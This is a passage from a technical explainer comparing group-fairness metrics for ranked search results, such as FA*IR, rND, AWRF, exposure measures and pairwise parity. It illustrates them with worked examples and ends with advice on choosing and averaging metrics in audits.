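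| FA\*IR | Count at every rank | Minimum share p | None | In a later version | Finds shortages only | No | Pass |
| Skew | Share of the top-k | Auditor's choice | None | One at a time | Yes | No | −0.92 at rank 5 |
| NDKL | Shares at every rank | Auditor's choice | Logarithmic | Yes | No | No | 0.30 |
| Viable-Λ | Exposure | Auditor's choice | A range of geometric curves | With another distance | Yes | No | Pass if λ can be below 0.19 |
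| AWRF | Exposure | Auditor's choice | Auditor's choice | Yes | No | No | 0.99 |
| Disparate treatment ratio | Exposure per unit of relevance | Equal ratios | Logarithmic | No | Yes | Yes | 1.58 if both groups are equally relevant |
| Expected exposure loss | Average exposure over many lists | Ideal rankings | Auditor's choice | Yes | No | Yes | Needs repeated lists |
| Pairwise parity | Who ranks above whom | Equal chances | None | Two at a time | Yes | No | −0.68 |
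| Condor | Similarity in rank and group | People with similar qualifications | None | Yes | No | Needs qualifications | Needs qualifications |

*Fair top-k ranking with multiple protected groups* presents the later version of FA\*IR, which replaces the coin toss with a draw among several groups (a multinomial distribution). This draw takes more time and memory to compute.

The scores are on different scales. For example, 0.99 is nearly perfect on AWRF but nearly the worst possible on rND. An auditor can compare them by dividing each metric's distance from parity by its distance in the worst case, when all five men are ranked first. By that standard, the ten-result list is 28% of the way to the worst case on rKL, 56% on AWRF, 60% on rND and 68% on pairwise parity. An auditor could therefore describe the same list as mildly or severely unfair, depending on the metric.

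### Counting pairs

Pairwise metrics pair every woman with every man and count the pairs in which the woman ranks higher. The Mann-Whitney U test uses the same count. In the ten-result list, the woman ranks higher in 4 of the 25 pairs.

Pairwise statistical parity turns the counts into a score:

$$\text{PSP} = \frac{\text{pairs with the woman higher} - \text{pairs with the man higher}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{4-21}{25} = -0.68$$

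The score runs from −1, when every man is ranked above every woman, to +1, when the reverse is true. It needs no cut-offs or attention curve, but like the U test it gives every pair the same weight, however far down the list the pair is.

Pairwise metrics also don't account for people whom the engine left out of the results. Suppose a search draws on equal numbers of women and men but returns M M F M M M M F M M. The woman ranks higher in 8 of the 16 woman-man pairs, so the list gets a perfect score of zero, although women hold only two of the ten places.

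A variant called pairwise accuracy measures how often the engine ranks the more relevant person higher, using only pairs in which the two people differ in relevance. If the engine does so in 90% of man-woman pairs where the man is more relevant, but in 70% of those where the woman is more relevant, the gap is 20 percentage points. Outside auditors can rarely calculate pairwise accuracy because they lack relevance scores.

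### Thirteen properties a metric might have

Schumacher and colleagues listed 13 properties that a fairness metric might reasonably have and checked 11 metrics against them. The table gives the properties in plain words, with women as the protected group. The exposure difference is women's average exposure minus men's, under the logarithmic model. A dash means the property doesn't apply.

| Property | rND, rKL, rRD and AWRF | Exposure difference | Disparate treatment ratio | Pairwise parity |
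|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shows which group is behind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Has a fixed minimum and maximum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Moves in women's favour when a woman swaps places with a man above her who is no more relevant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Changes more for a swap near the top than for the same swap lower down | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Changes when two people of the same gender swap into order of relevance | – | – | No | – |
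| 6. Stays the same when someone rescales the relevance scores | – | – | No | – |
| 7. Averages to a perfect score over random orders | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8. Has the same extreme scores for lists of any length | No | No | No | Yes |
| 9. Has the same extreme scores for any mix of groups | No | No | No | Yes |
| 10. Gives equally bad scores for putting all women last and all men last | No | No | No | Yes |
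| 11. In a very short list, scores one woman at the top above many at the bottom | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| 12. In a long list, does the opposite | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| 13. Moves against women when another man joins the end of the list | No | Yes | Yes | – |

Properties 7 to 10 apply to lists that include everyone in the pool, and properties 11 to 13 apply to lists that show only some of it. Pairwise parity meets every property that applies to it except the fourth. The rND family and AWRF meet only one property.

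That tally makes AWRF and the rND family look worse than they are, because several of the failures have the same cause, which is that these metrics measure distance from a target and ignore direction. For example, if the target for women is 25% of the exposure, the list M F gives them too much, at 39%. Adding a man at the end lowers their exposure to 30%, and AWRF rises from 0.984 to 0.998. Schumacher and colleagues count this as a failure on property 13, but a measure of distance should improve when the list gets closer to its target.

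Failing property 4 is a more serious fault in rND. The next table shows the effect of moving a woman up one place in the ten-result list, first near the top and then in the middle.

| Change | rND | Women's share of exposure | Pairs with the woman higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.388 | 4 of 25 |
| Swap ranks 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.417 | 5 of 25 |
| Swap ranks 5 and 6 | 0.20 | 0.395 | 5 of 25 |

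The swap near the top gives women four times as much extra exposure as the swap in the middle, but doesn't change rND. The swap in the middle cuts rND by two thirds, but only because it crosses a cut-off. Checking every rank, instead of only the cut-offs, would fix the problem in this example.

Property 8 matters when comparing searches. *Evaluating Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Lutz, Schumacher and colleagues, 2022) considers two lists in which the protected group makes up 40% of the people and takes all the last places. The exposure difference is −0.24 in the list of ten people and about −0.09 in the list of 100. A score of −0.07 therefore means a modest gap in the short list but nearly the worst possible order in the long one.

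The scale of the relevance scores can also reverse a verdict. Suppose a ranking lists candidates in the order M M F M F, with relevance scores of 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The disparate treatment ratio is 1.09, slightly in the men's favour. Many engineers would rescale these scores to run from 1 to 0, giving 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The order is the same, but the ratio is now 0.58, strongly in the women's favour. Rescaling lowers the women's average relevance from about 70% of the men's to less than 40%, so the women's unchanged exposure is much higher relative to their relevance. When Schumacher and colleagues shifted the relevance scores for five queries from the TREC competition, the verdict reversed for two of them. An auditor should use this metric only with relevance scores that have a meaningful zero, such as the probability that an employer would find the candidate suitable.

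### Where the metrics agree

Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, proved that rND, rKL, rRD, an exposure metric and pairwise parity all reach their best value at the same point. The proof assumes that the chance of finding a member of the favoured group never rises from one rank to the next. The result is about averages over many lists, so it doesn't guarantee that the metrics agree on any single list.

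They then used Yang and Stoyanovich's generator to make lists in which the protected group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the people, and averaged ten runs at each level of bias. The metrics rose and fell together, apart from skew, which can be positive or negative, and rRD, which rose sharply when the protected group took all the top places. But their scores for the worst cases differed. When a 20% minority was ranked last, rND, rKL and the exposure metric gave about 0.5 out of 1, while pairwise parity gave the maximum.

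The scores are low because a small minority's share of the top ranks can't fall far, even when all its members are excluded. Kuhlman and colleagues recommend pairwise parity for measuring bias, especially against a minority.

The metrics can disagree even about which group a ranking favors when the bias isn't consistent from top to bottom. In the list F M M M M F M F F F, women get slightly more than half the exposure if attention drops steeply with rank, but the woman ranks higher in only 6 of the 25 woman-man pairs, a score of −0.52.

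Kuhlman and colleagues checked the assumption on weekly lists from about 90 American football experts, each ranking the top ten quarterbacks. They split the players by conference and tested whether one conference's share rose or fell steadily with rank. In 10 of 15 weeks, the test found no significant departure from a steady pattern. This only weakly supports the assumption, because a test with little data often misses a departure. An auditor would also need many lists for the same search to run this test.

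### Where they disagree on real systems

Raj and Ekstrand used the metrics to order real systems from most to least fair. They compared four algorithms that recommended books to 5,000 Goodreads users, with women authors as the protected group. They also compared 14, 23 and 5 systems from three academic search tasks at TREC, with articles grouped by the economic development of their authors' countries.

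The metrics often put the systems in different orders, and pairs that agreed on one task often disagreed on another. In the preprint, expected exposure loss and AWRF with an equal-exposure target agreed with each other most consistently. Raj and Ekstrand (2022) published a revised comparison in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*, in which the most consistent pair was AWRF and a metric based on FA\*IR.

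Some of this disagreement could be due to chance. Four systems form six pairs, and two unrelated metrics would order at least five of those pairs the same way one time in six, and at least five the opposite way just as often. The tasks with 14 and 23 systems are better evidence. The metrics also differ in their targets and in whether they take relevance into account. Kuhlman and colleagues compared only metrics based on statistical parity, which helps explain why they found more agreement.

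The metric based on FA\*IR calculates, at each rank, the chance of getting so few protected people, then averages these chances over all the ranks. Raj and Ekstrand treat 1 as the fairest score. (They call the metric FAIR, but *FAIR* (2021) proposes a different metric under that name, which combines relevance and fairness.) The ten-result list scores 0.38. Strictly alternating men and women, starting with a man, scores 0.59, and putting all five women first scores 0.91. The score keeps rising well past parity as women are ranked further ahead of men. FA\*IR itself avoids this because it only passes or fails a list.

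Raj and Ekstrand also found that nearly all the metrics were sensitive to the stopping probability in the attention model. List length did not affect the metrics on the TREC tasks, but elsewhere it affected FAIR and the ratio-based metrics. Ratios become infinite or undefined when a group has no one on the list or no one relevant to the search.

Raj and Ekstrand dropped rND and related metrics because some group labels were missing. With the usual cut-offs, a list with fewer than ten labelled people counts as perfectly fair, and the worst possible order is hard to work out when some people's groups are unknown.

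Suppose the auditor can't label the woman at rank 3 of the ten-result list. If the auditor leaves her place blank, the top five has no known women and rND rises from 0.60 to 1.00. If the auditor deletes her and moves everyone below her up, rND falls to 0.55. Pairwise parity depends only on the order of the labelled people, so it goes from −0.68 to −0.90 in both cases. That is still a large change, so choosing a different metric doesn't make up for the missing label.

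None of these comparisons includes ties, which arise when an engine gives two people the same score and orders them arbitrarily. If the people at ranks 5 and 6 are tied, rND is 0.60 or 0.20 depending on who is listed first. A pairwise metric can count the tied pair as half a win for each side, giving women 4.5 of the 25 pairs. An outsider seldom knows which results are tied, but can look for pairs that keep switching order when the search is repeated.

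### Combining scores from many searches

Most audits cover many searches and report an average. Suppose a search for engineers returns M M F F and a search for nurses returns F F M M. Their pairwise scores are −1 and +1. The signed average is zero because the two opposite biases cancel out, while the average of the absolute values is 1, the worst possible score.

This is a realistic worry, since the outside audit of LinkedIn found opposite gaps in different occupations.

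Dropping the signs creates the opposite problem, as with MinSkew, because chance deviations no longer cancel. An engine that shuffles two women and two men at random produces six equally likely patterns, with scores of −1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Without signs, their average is 0.5, so a neutral engine appears halfway to the worst case.

| Engine | Average with signs | Average without signs |
|---|---|---|
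| M M F F for every search | −1 | 1 |
| M M F F for engineers, F F M M for nurses | 0 | 1 |
| M F M F for engineers, F M F M for nurses | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random order for every search | 0 | 0.5 |

The last two engines have the same averages, although only one of them is biased. An auditor can tell them apart by averaging the signed scores separately for each kind of search. The biased engine will average −0.5 for engineers and +0.5 for nurses, while the random one will approach zero for both. If the engine reshuffles its results each time, the auditor can collect the scores by repeating the same searches. If it always returns the same list, the auditor needs many similar searches, such as searches for the same job in different cities.

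The error from dropping signs shrinks as lists get longer. For random orders with equal numbers of women and men, the average pairwise score without signs is 0.31 for ten people and about 0.09 for 100. An auditor comparing a site with short lists to one with long lists could mistake this difference for a difference in fairness.

Averaging ratios can also make a fair engine look biased. If an engine ranks one man and one woman in random order, the ratio of the woman's exposure to the man's is 0.63 half the time and 1.58 the other half. The average is 1.11, which looks like a bias towards women. If the auditor divides the man's exposure by the woman's instead, the same engine appears to favour men by the same amount. Taking logarithms before averaging, as skew does, removes this bias when the groups are the same size.

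### Choosing a metric

The three comparisons lead to different recommendations. Kuhlman and colleagues prefer pairwise parity, Raj and Ekstrand prefer AWRF for single lists, and Schumacher and colleagues suggest pairwise parity for complete lists and exposure metrics for partial ones. The last recommendation is the most useful to an outsider, who can often find out whether the list includes everyone who matched. Auditors should choose the metric before seeing the results, since trying several and reporting one makes it easy to get a preferred answer.

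- Do the people shown, taken together, match the workforce? Use the difference of shares, as the image audits do. The main objection is that it ignores order.
- Is a group missing from the first page? Report the number of people from each group at the end of the page, with skew as a summary. Skew exaggerates gaps for small groups and is undefined when a group is absent, which is the case that matters most.
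- Could the shortage be luck? Use FA\*IR for a page from a large pool, or the shuffling version for a complete list. The main objection is that a pass on a short list says little.
- Does one group rank lower throughout a complete list? Use pairwise parity. Its weakness is that it ignores how attention falls with rank.
- Which group gets the attention? Report each group's share of exposure under several plausible attention curves. This shows the direction, which a single AWRF score hides, but the verdict may depend on a curve that the auditor rarely knows.
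- Are several groups treated alike? Use AWRF or NDKL, and print each group's share next to the score. One number for many groups can hide serious harm to a small one.
- Does exposure match merit? Use the disparate treatment ratio for one list, or expected exposure loss for repeated ones. Both are only as fair as the relevance scores they use.
- Does group still matter among people with similar qualifications? Use a regression to estimate the size and direction of the gap, and Condor to check for patterns that a regression could miss. An unseen qualification could explain any gap that either method finds.
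- Is one engine getting fairer over time? Most of the parity metrics will do, since they tend to move together, but rRD is best avoided. The lists must stay similar in length and group mix, or the score can change when the engine's treatment of the groups has not.
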